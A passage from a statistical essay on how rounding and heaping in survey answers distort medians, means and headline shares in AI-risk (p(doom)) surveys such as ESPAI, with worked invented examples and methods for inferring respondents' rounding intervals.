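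In the German data, the two groups overlap a lot, because the 0.92-point difference between them is modest compared with how much standard deviations varied among households. If the values in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen household with a round forecast would be more uncertain than one without about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Habit could explain part of the rounding. Many of the households also took part in the survey in June or August, and about 90 percent of them used multiples of 5 for the same share of their answers from one month to the next, although most changed their forecast and the spread of their probabilities. Much of this consistency could be chance, because if 92 percent use only multiples of 5 in any month, about 85 percent would do so two months running even if their choices in the two months were unrelated.

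### Binder's measure of uncertainty

The economist Carola Binder has used rounding to estimate how likely a particular answer is to come from an uncertain person. Her 2014 paper, *Consumer Inflation Uncertainty and the Macroeconomy*, uses data from the Michigan Survey of Consumers, in which about 500 American households a month forecast inflation as a whole number. From 1978 to 2013, an average of 48 percent of these forecasts were multiples of 5, while actual inflation was close to a multiple of 5 only 10 percent of the time.

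In Binder's model, people whose uncertainty is above some threshold report the nearest multiple of 5, and everyone else reports the nearest whole number. An answer of 7 must come from the more certain group, but a 10 could come from either. Binder fits a separate bell curve to each group's forecasts for the month and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a given 10 came from the uncertain group. On average, she put 34 percent of numerical answers in that group, though 48 percent were multiples of 5.

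The chance that a round answer came from an uncertain person depends largely on how many people gave the neighbouring answers, as Binder explains in the Mercatus Center's *Consumer Inflation Uncertainty Is Rising*. Suppose 30 people answer 10, three answer 9 and three answer 11. If the more certain people's answers vary smoothly, about three of the 30 tens came from them, so each ten has a 90 percent chance of coming from someone in the uncertain group. If 15 people had answered 9 and 15 had answered 11, the chance would be only 50 percent. In a 2015 talk, *Measuring Uncertainty Based on Rounding*, she gave the example of 1990, when many people forecast 5 percent inflation because inflation was near that level.

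Binder had good grounds for linking round forecasts to uncertainty. Forecasts that were multiples of 5 missed actual inflation by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for other forecasts. The gap is partly because 15 and 20 are very high forecasts, but people who said 5 also made larger errors than people who said 4 or 6. When households took the survey again six months later, those who had given round forecasts changed them by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the others. They were also more likely to answer "don't know" the second time (6.6 percent against 4.0).

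Binder's method could already be applied to p(doom), but the result would be easy to misread. Among the listed answers to Bensinger's survey, eleven are exactly 10 percent and none is 9 or 11 percent. By Binder's reasoning, nearly all of those 10 percent answers would come from the uncertain group. But the calculation can only establish that the respondents rounded. The model assumes that they rounded because they were uncertain, which is the point the three views disagree about. Binder could check her assumption against later inflation, but no one can do the same for human extinction. The nearest substitute would be to survey the same researchers twice and see whether those who gave round answers revise them more.

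### Experiments that change uncertainty

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Uncertainty causes rounding*, Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2013) varied how uncertain participants were about the quantity they had to estimate. This let them test whether uncertainty causes rounding or is only correlated with it. They found that greater uncertainty made participants' beliefs more spread out, which in turn led to more rounding.

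The task was to detect colours, and the harder versions created more uncertainty. In a preliminary paper, *Dissecting Heaping in Response Data*, McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2023) object that difficulty and uncertainty therefore changed together. They illustrate the difference with two questions. A 365-day year has 31,536,000 seconds, but someone asked for the number without a calculator may say "about 30 million" because the multiplication is tedious. Guessing the average price of petrol next month takes no arithmetic, but nobody knows the answer, so people say $3.50 instead of $3.43.

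In experiments used to separate the two causes, 584 people made 17,328 forecasts of inflation in simulated economies and earned more for accurate forecasts. They also gave a range for each forecast. A narrower range paid more, but a range that missed the actual figure paid nothing, so the width was a fairly reliable measure of their uncertainty. Participants were more uncertain when they gave rounder forecasts. The table gives the averages for forecasts one period ahead, in hundredths of a percentage point.

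| Forecast | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Not rounded | 19.7 |
| Multiple of 10 | 23.1 |
| Multiple of 20 | 27.2 |
| Multiple of 50 | 31.4 |

Some participants saw a central bank's forecast as a single number, which made the task easier. They rounded less than those who saw no forecast. Others saw how uncertain the bank was, with or without the number. McMahon and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and complexity each increase rounding. The results for the group that saw only the bank's uncertainty are harder to interpret, because those participants also had no number to start from.

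Uncertainty and the wish to save effort probably both lead people to round when they state a p(doom). Nobody knows whether a catastrophe will happen, and reasoning it through as Carlsmith did requires multiplying several probabilities. Few survey respondents will do that, so some of their rounding may come from saving effort. The experiments show that uncertainty can make people round, but not how much of the heaping at 10 percent it causes. Their participants also learn the true figure within minutes, which someone forecasting extinction can't do.

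Dovern (2026), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, registered a trial to test outside the laboratory whether uncertainty affects rounding. Dovern planned to change how uncertain randomly chosen households were by showing them either past inflation or the range of experts' forecasts, and then check whether their own forecasts became more or less round. Everyone who gave a whole number would also have to say why, to show whether people whose rounding changes because of uncertainty give uncertainty as the reason.

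### Professional forecasters

Among professional economic forecasters, the relationship between rounding and uncertainty is reversed. Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, studied forecasts for 2000 to 2017 from one survey by the European Central Bank and one by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Participants divided 100 percent among ranges of inflation, economic growth and unemployment. In about three quarters of the forecasts, most of the probabilities were multiples of 5.

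The forecasters who rounded spread their probabilities over about four ranges, while the others used about eight. The rounders' variance was only about half as large, but their errors were about the same size, so they had no good reason to be more confident. For forecasts a year or more ahead, the rounders were much too confident, while the others judged their likely errors better.

The arithmetic of rounding didn't create this difference. When Glas and Hartmann rounded the finer forecasts to multiples of 5, the variance fell by only 7 to 11 percent. The people who rounded must therefore have differed in some other way in how they made their forecasts.

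Glas and Hartmann suggest that rounders rely on their own judgement while the others use statistical models, which easily produce figures such as 12.37 percent. People who rely on judgement may consider too few possible outcomes and so become overconfident. In 2008 the ECB asked its forecasters about their methods, and 79 percent said that their probabilities came from judgement. In the survey for the same quarter, about 79 percent of the forecasts consisted mostly of multiples of 5. The match gives the explanation some support, but the two groups may not contain the same people, and the ECB hasn't released the individual answers needed to check. The match was looser in 2013, when about 38 percent of forecasts did not consist mostly of multiples of 5, while 26 to 33 percent of forecasters said they used a model at least in part.

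In the ECB survey, forecasters who rounded their probabilities were no more likely than others to round their single best forecast. Similarly, a researcher may round dates for the arrival of human-level AI to the nearest decade but not round probabilities, or vice versa.

It is hard to say which pattern AI researchers would follow. They are technically trained, like the professional forecasters, but hardly any have a model of extinction that would produce decimals, so most rely on judgement whether or not they round. The 2.76 percent from the flowchart on the Effective Altruism Forum is an exception, because its decimals came from a calculation. People with round p(doom) figures are less sure of them than people with finer figures if the German pattern applies, and too sure of them if the professional pattern applies.

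### Tests for AI risk

Survey teams could find out by adding a few questions or changing how they ask them. Each of the three views makes predictions about what would happen. Take people who have said 10 percent:

| Test | If the belief is vague | If the number is a message | If it is a considered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the number is exact or approximate | "Approximate", and 5 or 20 would do almost as well | No firm prediction, since the belief may be somewhere else | "Approximate", but 10 is clearly better than 5 or 20 |
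| Compare anonymous with public answers | Equally round | Rounder in public, and perhaps higher or lower | Equally round |
| Ask for a range | Wide, and widest for people with the roundest answers | In private, the range may not include 10 | Includes 10, and the person can explain both ends |
| Give people more time and information | Finer numbers, if thinking makes the belief less vague | No change while the audience stays the same | The number may move but stays round |

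The simplest test is to ask whether an answer is exact or approximate. People with vague beliefs and people with considered estimates should both say "approximate", so the survey would also have to ask which other numbers they would accept. Neither Bensinger's survey nor ESPAI's risk questions asked about precision. A version of the Bundesbank's list of reasons could easily follow a risk question, with an added option such as "I wanted to show that I take the risk seriously". Some people who rounded for that reason would not admit it, so the share choosing that option would be a minimum estimate of how many did.

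A careful reasoner can still give a wide range, so a wide range doesn't show that someone picked the number casually. Carlsmith reasoned more carefully than almost anyone who has published a p(doom), and his low and high values gave results from about 0.1 to about 40 percent. A more useful test would compare ranges across many people to see whether those with rounder answers also give wider ranges, as McMahon and colleagues did for inflation. ESPAI doesn't collect ranges, and Kauk's ranges came from language models.

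There is a little evidence on whether more thought leads to finer numbers. Carlsmith's estimate was still round after he revised it, and most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were round even though accuracy counted. Both cases favour the considered-estimate view, or at least show that thinking hard doesn't stop people rounding. The Harvard event provides no evidence on this question because its audience could choose only from wide ranges. In a proper test, a random half of respondents would write down their reasons before giving a number.

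The best evidence on whether people round differently in public than they do anonymously is still Hinton's two figures, both of which are round. ESPAI's answers are all anonymous, so they can't show a difference, but the survey has enough respondents to test for one. If 75 percent of anonymous answers and 85 percent of named answers were multiples of 5, a survey would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In 2023, 1,321 people answered ESPAI's general question. Some researchers would refuse to be named, however, and those who agreed might round differently from the rest. The survey team would therefore have to ask everyone for permission to publish their names, then divide only those who agreed between the two groups.

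## What heaping does to medians and headline shares

Most readers of AI-risk surveys see only a median or the share of respondents at or above some threshold, not the individual answers. Both statistics behave oddly when most answers sit on a few round numbers. For example, the median can stay the same when nearly a fifth of respondents change their answers, then double when two respondents change theirs.

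### An invented sample

The 101 answers below are an invented example. Their median, interquartile range and mean are close to those for ESPAI's general question in 2023.

| Stated probability (percent) | People | People at or below this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 | 28 |
| 5 | 24 | 52 |
| 10 | 20 | 72 |
| 20 | 13 | 85 |
| 50 | 12 | 97 |
| 90 | 4 | 101 |

The median, the 51st answer, is 5 percent, because 28 people said 0 or 1 percent and 52 said 5 percent or less. The quartiles are 1 percent (the 26th answer) and 20 percent (the 76th), so the interquartile range is 19 points. The mean is 15.4 percent.

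Suppose two of the people who said 5 percent had said 10 instead. Fifty people would then be at 5 percent or below, so the median, which is the 51st answer, would double to 10 percent. The mean would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

Now suppose those two keep their original answers and all 18 people who said 1 percent switch to 5 percent. The median is still 5 percent, because those 18 were below the middle of the list before and none of them has moved past it.

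When answers are heaped, the median identifies the heap that contains the middle person, but not how close that person is to the edge of the heap. If 24 of 101 people say 5 percent, the median is 5 percent whenever 27 to 50 people say 10 percent or more, so that group could almost double without changing the median. If the group were already at 50 and one more person switched to 10 percent, the median would double to 10 percent.

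When many answers fall exactly on a threshold, a headline share depends heavily on whether it includes the threshold itself. In the sample, 49 percent of people said 10 percent or more, but only 29 percent said more than 10. The difference is the 20 people who said exactly 10. If the answers had followed a smooth exponential curve with the same mean, only about three people would have said 10, and it would hardly matter whether a journalist wrote "at least" or "more than".

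### The grouped-data median

Statisticians often estimate a median when they know only how many people fall into each range, such as an income bracket. They assume that the people in a range are spread evenly across it, and find the point with half of all the people on either side. The same method works for heaps if each heap stands for a rounding interval.

The grouped-data median is *L* + *w* × (*N*/2 − *F*)/*f*, where *N* is the number of people, *L* is the lower end of the interval that contains the middle answer, *w* is the width of that interval, *f* is the number of people in it and *F* is the number of people below it.

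In the invented sample, an answer of 5 percent represents beliefs from 2.5 to 7.5 percent, and an answer of 10 percent represents beliefs from 7.5 to 15 percent. Twenty-eight people are below 2.5 percent and 24 answer 5 percent, so the grouped-data median is 2.5 + 5 × (50.5 − 28)/24, or about 7.2 percent. If two people answer 10 percent instead of 5, the median rises just into the higher interval, to 7.5 + 7.5 × (50.5 − 50)/22, or about 7.7 percent.

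| Version of the sample | Median | Grouped-data median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| Two people move from 5 to 10 | 10 | 7.7 | 15.5 |
| Eighteen people move from 1 to 5 | 5 | 7.3 | 16.1 |

The ordinary median exaggerates the first change and does not reflect the second, while the grouped-data median shows both as small. This arguably understates the second change, but every median gives little weight to changes far below the middle.

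The method works only if people actually rounded. If everyone who said 5 percent believed something between 4.5 and 5.5, and everyone who said 10 believed something between 9.5 and 10.5, the grouped-data median would be 5.4 and would jump to 9.5 when the two people moved. That jump would be real, because nobody would hold a belief in between. The method also gives everyone who says 5 percent the same interval, although some people round more coarsely than others.

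Spreading out the heaps also changes the headline share. If the beliefs of the 20 people who said 10 percent are spread evenly from 7.5 to 15 percent, a third of them believe the risk is below 10 percent. About 42 percent of the sample then believe the risk is 10 percent or more, compared with the 49 percent who said so.

### Two ESPAI questions with different medians

The table gives the ESPAI results relevant to these effects, with probabilities and shares in percent. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from AI Impacts and from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio. The shares given as "under 50" and "at least 50" are inferred from the medians.

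| Year | Question | People | Median | Mean | Share giving 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Extremely bad" outcome | 559 | 5 | 14 | 48 |
| 2022 | General | 149 | 5 | 15.7 | under 50 |
| 2022 | Loss of control | 162 | 10 | 20.5 | at least 50 |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5 | 9 | 38 |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 | 47 |
| 2023 | Loss of control | 661 | 10 | 19.4 | 51 |
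| 2023 | Within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 | 41 |
| 2024 | General | not given | 10 | 18.3 | at least 50 |
| 2024 | Three versions combined | 1,489 | not given | 18.2 | 51 |

In both 2022 and 2023, the median for loss of control was twice the median for the general question. Taken literally, these medians are inconsistent. The general question covers extinction or permanent disempowerment from any future AI advance, and the loss-of-control question covers only the cases where people can't control the AI systems, so its probability can't be higher. No respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions.

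Katja Grace called the result weird when she reported it for AI Impacts in August 2022. She suggested that it might have arisen only because different people got the two questions and the median was "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%". The median for the loss-of-control question was also near that divide in the 2023 data. The highest share that Grace and colleagues reported at 10 percent or more was 51.4 percent, and the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025, confirms that this share belongs to the loss-of-control question. It represents 340 of the 661 people, and a median of 10 needs at least 331, so if ten of the 340 had answered 5 instead, the median would have been below 10.

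The median might not have fallen all the way to 5, because a few people probably answered 6, 7, 8 or 9, and one of those could have been the middle answer. If 51.4 percent of all such researchers would answer 10 or higher, a new sample of 661 would have a median below 10 about 23 percent of the time.

More answers would have had to change to move the median on the general question. About 620 of 1,321 people gave 10 percent or more, and the median would have been 10 if about 40 more had done so. The shares of the two groups answering 10 percent or more differ by 4 percentage points, but one group's median is twice the other's.

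The wording may instead have made the narrower event seem likelier. People often judge a specific story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, because the details make it easier to imagine. Unlike "future AI advances", "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes how the catastrophe would happen. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking how likely the catastrophe would be if people lost control, which would raise their answers.

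There is good evidence that wording played a part. The same difference appeared in 2023 with a much larger sample, and the means also differ. The gap between the means in 2022 was 4.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5, so it could have been chance. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points, with a margin of about 2.3. The difference in shares is less conclusive, at 4 points with a margin of nearly 5.

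Both explanations are probably right. The wording seems to have raised people's answers a little, and because the middle answer was near the edge of a heap, a small rise was enough to double the median. Chance alone, the first part of Grace's suggestion, is now hard to believe.

The version with a 100-year limit should get lower answers than the general question, since it leaves out later catastrophes, and it did. The share at 10 percent or more was about 6 points lower and the mean 1.8 points lower. Yet the median was 5 percent for both, while between the other two questions, whose shares differed by only 4 points, one median was double the other.

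Comparisons between groups of researchers have the same problem. On the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues report a median of 10 percent for people with first degrees from Asia and 5 percent for those with first degrees from Europe or North America. The gap could reflect a large difference in opinion, or a small one that moves the median from one round number to the next. Equal medians can also hide a difference. People in universities and people in industry both had a median of 5 percent, but they could have done so even if 30 percent of one group and 48 percent of the other gave answers of 10 percent or more.

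Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject had a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. A median of 9 is unusual because few people give that answer. Either the middle person answered 9, or the group had an even number of people and the two middle answers, such as 8 and 10, averaged 9. In both cases, the middle of the group fell between two heaps, where there are few answers, so almost exactly half of the group gave 10 percent or more.

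### Changes from one survey to the next

The median probability given for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median didn't change because the middle response was in the heap of answers at 5 percent in both years. It was well inside the heap in 2023, but in 2022 it was so near the upper edge that the median would have been 10 percent if about a dozen more of the 559 respondents had answered 10 or above.

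A rough grouped-data median fell by about a third between 2022 and 2023, from about 7 percent to 4.5 percent, and the mean fell by a similar proportion. In 2023, 42.2 percent of respondents gave less than 5 percent, and 20 percent gave from 5 to just under 10. Treating the second group as a heap at 5, and assuming that everyone who answered below 5 percent believes less than 2.5 percent, gives a median of about 4.5 percent. The size of the heap in 2022 isn't known, but any heap containing between 10 and 25 percent of respondents gives a median between 6.5 and 7.1 percent.

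It is less clear that researchers became less worried. The means for the general and loss-of-control questions hardly moved over the same period. The change on the general question has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a 5-point fall like the one on the "extremely bad" question is unlikely. AI Impacts also surveyed authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, although Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two had similar opinions to the rest. Someone who saw only the medians would not know there was anything to explain.

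The median was the same in 2016 and 2022, but the share of respondents who answered 50 percent or more tripled. AI Impacts considered this the most notable difference between the two surveys. The median did not reflect the change because those answers were far above it.

These examples weaken claims that opinion has been stable. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues call answers to three questions about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of progress driven by AI, "remarkably stable since 2016". Their evidence is that nearly all the medians stayed the same: 20, 80 and 10 percent, and the range from 41 to 60 percent. Opinion may well have been stable, but if a quarter of respondents say 20 percent, the share giving higher answers can change by up to 25 points while the median stays at 20.

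Large changes in a median need the same caution. The median for an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022. The median had to pass everyone who answered between 10 and 20, including all those who said 15. That requires a bigger shift in opinion than a move from 5 to 10, because hardly anyone answers between 5 and 10, but the medians alone don't show how much bigger.

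Not every survey of this population has produced a round median. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question of people who had published at two of the same conferences, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2 percent. Their medians for two other outcomes were 27 and 16 percent. Medians like these are unlikely if most answers are multiples of 5, so their respondents may have rounded less, or the form or analysis may have differed. An analyst would have to compare the full sets of answers before treating the gap between 2 and 5 percent as a disagreement between the two groups.

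The most striking jump is in the December 2024 survey. On the general question, Portfolio reports that the median doubled from the year before, from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose by about an eighth, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

The shares fit the smaller change better. In 2024, 51 percent of people answering any of the three extinction questions gave 10 percent or more, compared with about 47 percent in 2023 when the same three questions are combined. The mean rose from 16.6 to 18.2. The rise in the share is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 3 points, so researchers probably did become somewhat more worried. Some of the rise could also come from a different mix of the three questions, since Portfolio doesn't report how many people answered each.

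The 2024 median also only just reached 10 percent. Of the 1,489 people, roughly 760, or 51 percent, gave at least 10 percent, so the median for the three questions combined can't be lower than 10. If about 15 of them had answered 5 instead, it would have been below 10. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports a median of 10 and a mean of 18 for all 1,489 in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, though Portfolio gives its median for the general question alone.

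AI researchers' median answer to the general question did not change from 2022 to 2023, then doubled in a little over a year. The mean rose gradually, from 15.7 to 16.2 to 18.3 percent, which is a more believable picture of how their concern changed.

### "At least" or "more than" 10 percent

In the main text of the preprint, Grace and colleagues write that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents "estimated a greater than 10% chance" of extinction or severe disempowerment. The caption to the chart of the same figures reads "10% or higher", and the abstract uses "at least". With a large heap at 10 percent, the shares under these two definitions could differ by 20 percentage points.

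"At least" is correct, because the 51.4 percent must include people who answered exactly 10 percent on the loss-of-control question. If they had all answered more than 10, the median would have been above 10, but it was reported as exactly 10. The journal version, published 21 months later, rounds the shares to whole numbers but still has "greater than" in the text and "10% or higher" in the caption.

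Another figure in the journal version's appendix fails the same test. Grace and colleagues report that 71 percent of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. Their median should then be above 10, but a second table gives a median of 5 for people who had "thought more". The totals don't fit either. Adding that 71 percent to the 34 percent reported for the 621 people who had thought little about it gives about 1,000 people. Only about 1,020 people in the whole survey gave 10 percent or more, which would leave about 20 among everyone else. One of the figures or labels is probably wrong, so this table is poor evidence that thinking about the subject makes people more worried.

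AI Impacts also used the stronger wording in a January 2024 post on X, where it wrote that about a third to a half of respondents "give over 10%". DailyAI reproduces the post just below its own summary of the survey, which says "at least a 10% chance".

The published figures allow a wide range for the share of respondents who actually gave more than 10 percent. On the 2023 question about an extremely bad outcome, 38 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more, and about one in ten gave 25 percent or more. The share above 10 percent could be between about 10 and 38 percent, depending on how many people said exactly 10. For the three extinction questions in 2024, Portfolio's figures put it between 26 and 51 percent.

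The share of respondents above a 5 percent threshold depends heavily on whether answers of exactly 5 percent count. In 2023, 57.8 percent of the researchers surveyed gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 percent. The median was 5 percent, so no more than half can have given a higher figure, and it would be wrong to report that most researchers said "more than 5 percent."

Survey teams could avoid the problem by putting the threshold in a gap between heaps. In the invented sample, 49 percent of people give a probability of more than 7 percent, and the share giving 7 percent or more is the same. A threshold of 7 looks arbitrary in a headline, but confusing "more than" with "or more" would not change the result.

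### The claim about half of AI researchers

A popular summary of these surveys is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. The summary goes back to the 2022 ESPAI, where two results support it. The median for loss of control was 10 percent, so at least half of the respondents to that question gave 10 percent or more. On the question about an extremely bad outcome, 48 percent gave 10 percent or more. The general question supports the summary less well, since its median was 5 percent, so fewer than half gave 10 percent or more.

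People on an online forum argued over how to state the claim that half of the respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. One of them, who had looked at the data, wanted to replace "at least 10%" with "10%", since 10% was the median. That would be a mistake, because the half included people who said 20%, 50% or 90% as well as people who said 10%. Another participant defended "at least" and added that the true share was probably above half. When many people answer exactly 10%, the median can fall anywhere among those answers, but all of them count towards the share who said at least 10%.

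The second participant was right about the arithmetic. In the invented sample, where 20 people answered 10 percent, a median of 10 percent means that the share answering 10 percent or more could be anywhere from just over 50 percent to about 70 percent. The correction was small, at least for the next survey. In 2023, the share answering 10 percent or more on the loss-of-control question was 51.4 percent, because the median fell at the very bottom of the heap of 10 percent answers.

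People who repeat the "half" claim often mention that 738 researchers took part in the 2022 survey, but only 162 of them answered the loss-of-control question. The survey gave its questions to random subsets, so the smaller group isn't biased. But with 162 people, the margin of error for a share near 50 percent is about 8 points, so the reported "half" could easily have been 43 or 57 percent.

Later surveys have made the claim more secure. In 2023, the shares for the four question wordings ranged from 38 to 51 percent, so "half" was accurate for one wording and too high for the others. The 2024 share of 51 percent comes from 1,489 people and covers three wordings, so "half" is a fair summary of the newest data.

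The word "extinction" in the headline is too narrow because, as Portfolio points out about the 2024 results, the questions also count similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which people might survive. The sample was also narrower than "AI researchers" suggests. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less at such venues than they used to.

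The claim is also about what people said, and some of those who said 10 percent may believe the risk is slightly lower. Suppose a fifth of the 2024 respondents typed exactly 10, and that this group's beliefs were spread evenly from 7.5 to 15 percent. A third of the group would then believe the risk is below 10 percent, and the share of all respondents who believe it is 10 percent or more would be about 44 percent. "Half" would overstate that share, but the more important point, that a very large minority consider the risk substantial, would still hold.

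A cruder error is to read the median as the share of researchers who expect an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts warned against this error in 2023, in reference to the 2022 survey. A median of 5 percent means that the researcher in the middle puts the chance of such an outcome at 5 percent. Nearly half of the respondents to that survey put it at 10 percent or above.

### Why survey teams still use medians

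Despite these problems, survey teams have a good reason to report medians. A few very high answers can pull up a mean but not a median, whether the people who give them are sincere, careless or trying to influence the result.

Means depend heavily on the highest answers. In the invented sample, the 16 people who said 50 or 90 percent contribute 9.5 of the mean's 15.4 points. The effect is present but less extreme in real surveys. In the 2022 ESPAI, 9 percent of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 50 percent or more, so they contributed at least 4.5 of the mean's 14 points.

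Those high answers may themselves be heaps. As evidence from health surveys suggests, some people who say 50 may have no idea, and others may believe 30 or 35 and round very coarsely. If six of the twelve people at 50 percent have no idea and the analyst leaves them out, the mean falls from 15.4 to 13.2 and the grouped-data median from 7.2 to 6.6, while the ordinary median stays at 5. If instead the beliefs of all twelve averaged 35 percent, the mean of everyone's beliefs would be 13.6. The median wouldn't change, because all twelve would still be above it.

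Heaping therefore distorts the median and the mean at different places on the scale. The median is vulnerable when the middle of the sorted answers is near the edge of a heap, as it has been in ESPAI since at least 2022. Answers of 50 can distort the mean if people who give them don't mean an even chance. A change that appears in the median, the mean and the share at 10 percent or more is unlikely to come from rounding alone. The rise between 2023 and 2024 appears in all three, but the 2-point increase in the mean is a better guide to its size than the doubling of the median.

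## Comparing people who round differently

Anna rounds to the nearest 5 percent and gives a p(doom) of 5 percent. Ben rounds to the nearest 10 and gives 10 percent. Anna's belief lies between 2.5 and 7.5 percent and Ben's between 5 and 15, so both could believe the risk is 6 percent. Anna could even be more worried than Ben, if she believes 7 percent and he believes 5.5. Or Ben could consider the risk up to six times as large as Anna does.

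The order can flip only because Anna and Ben round in different steps. If two people use the same steps, whoever gives the higher number also has the higher belief. If their steps differ, the order is certain only when their answers differ by at least half the sum of the two steps. For Anna and Ben that is 7.5 points, but their answers are only 5 points apart.

A single answer limits how coarse a person's steps can be, since someone who answers in steps of 10 would not say 5. For each answer, the table shows the coarsest step that fits, out of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50. All figures are percentages.

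| Answers | Coarsest steps that fit | Possible beliefs | Is the order certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 | 2.5–7.5 and 5–15 | No |
| 10 and 15 | 10 and 5 | 5–15 and 12.5–17.5 | No |
| 10 and 20 | 10 and 10 | 5–15 and 15–25 | Yes |
| 10 and 50 | 10 and 50 | 5–15 and 25–75 | Yes |
| 1 and 50 | 1 and 50 | 0.5–1.5 and 25–75 | Yes |

The difference between 1 and 50 percent remains large under any plausible rounding. Even with the coarsest steps, the person who says 50 considers the risk at least 16 times as large, or more than 8 times if the person who says 1 uses that number for anything up to 3 percent. The exception is someone who says 50 to mean "I don't know", because that answer has no rounding interval.

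### Inferring a person's steps

Most people who disagree about p(doom) give numbers closer together than 1% and 50%, so it helps to know how coarsely each person rounds. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari developed a way to infer this from a person's answers to the 2006 Health and Retirement Study, which had 38 probability questions on subjects such as living to 75 and leaving an inheritance. If all of a person's answers on a subject were multiples of 10, and at least one was not 0, 50 or 100, they assumed the person rounded to the nearest 10. A single answer such as 35 was enough for them to assume rounding to the nearest 5.

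*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, co-written by Pamela Giustinelli, extended the work to all seven rounds of the survey from 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. In 2006 only about 16 percent of respondents gave any answer that wasn't a multiple of 5, and most of them did so only very close to 0 or 100. Just 4 percent ever gave a number like 37 or 62.

About 61 percent of respondents answered more finely near the ends of the scale when asked about their personal finances, compared with 45 percent for their health and 40 percent for the wider economy. A question about an unlikely event, having to pay medical bills of $8,000 or more in the coming year, was among those that got the most fine answers. Even so, more than nine in ten answers to it were round. About 7 percent were non-round numbers near the ends, such as 2 or 3, and almost none were non-round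 numbers in the middle.

The method depends on people keeping the same rounding habits over time. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents into seven categories by their least rounded answer to the twelve questions that appeared in every round of the survey. From 2006 to 2008, 41 percent stayed in the same category and another 38 percent moved to a neighbouring one. They call this remarkable stability, but much of it could arise by chance because most people are in two neighbouring categories. If people's categories in the two years were unrelated, about 30 percent would still match and another 40 percent would be neighbours.

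The habit does seem to last. Between 2002 and 2014, 39 percent stayed in the same category, compared with about 29 percent by chance, so the link between earlier and later categories was nearly as strong after twelve years as after two. Twelve questions are probably too few to measure a lasting habit well, since a single unusual answer can move someone to another category, but pooling many answers reduces that problem. The 2022 journal version of *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* also reports that the method passed a check against answers from 2016.

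### The method applied to five answers

The procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the scale into two tails, 0 to 24 and 76 to 100, and a centre, 25 to 75.
2. In the tails and in the centre separately, find the finest steps that at least two of the person's answers support. One of the two has to be on the subject in question, but the other can come from another subject.
3. Replace each answer with an interval that runs from half a step below it to half a step above.

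Answers near 25 and 75 need extra rules, because the interval can cross from a tail into the centre. Someone who uses only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 is assumed to round to the nearest 25 in the centre, where the 2010 method would have assumed rounding to the nearest 5.

Suppose an invented respondent, Carla, answers five questions about AI risk, in percent:

| Event | Answer | Interval |
|---|---|---|
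| AI causes human extinction at any time | 10 | 7.5–12.5 |
| AI causes human extinction within 100 years | 5 | 2.5–7.5 |
| An AI-assisted attack kills a million people by 2050 | 15 | 12.5–17.5 |
| AI systems do $1 trillion of damage by 2070 | 40 | 35–45 |
| A developer loses control of an AI system by 2035 | 60 | 55–65 |

Three of Carla's answers are in the lower tail. Two of these, 5 and 15, are multiples of 5 but not of 10, so she gets steps of 5 in the tails. Her two answers in the centre are both multiples of 10, so she gets steps of 10 there.

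Carla and Ben both give a p(doom) of 10 percent, but Carla's answer could mean anything from 7.5 to 12.5 percent, and Ben's anything from 5 to 15 percent. Anna's belief is at most 7.5 percent, so Carla must be at least as worried as Anna, but Ben could be less worried than her.

One different answer would change this conclusion. If Carla had answered 20 instead of 15 to the third question, only her 5 would support the finer steps, and the interval for her p(doom) would widen to 5 to 15. The 2010 method would have kept it at 7.5 to 12.5 because of the 5. Giustinelli and colleagues prefer the stricter rule because an interval that is too narrow can leave out what the person believes, while one that is too wide only makes the conclusion vaguer than necessary.

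### Bounds on a group's mean

The same intervals give bounds for a group. Two more people join the example. David says 1 and uses steps of 1, and Elena says 50 and uses steps of 50.

| Person | Stated p(doom) | Steps | Lowest belief | Highest belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Anna | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Carla | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Elena | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
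| Mean | 15.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 22.3 |

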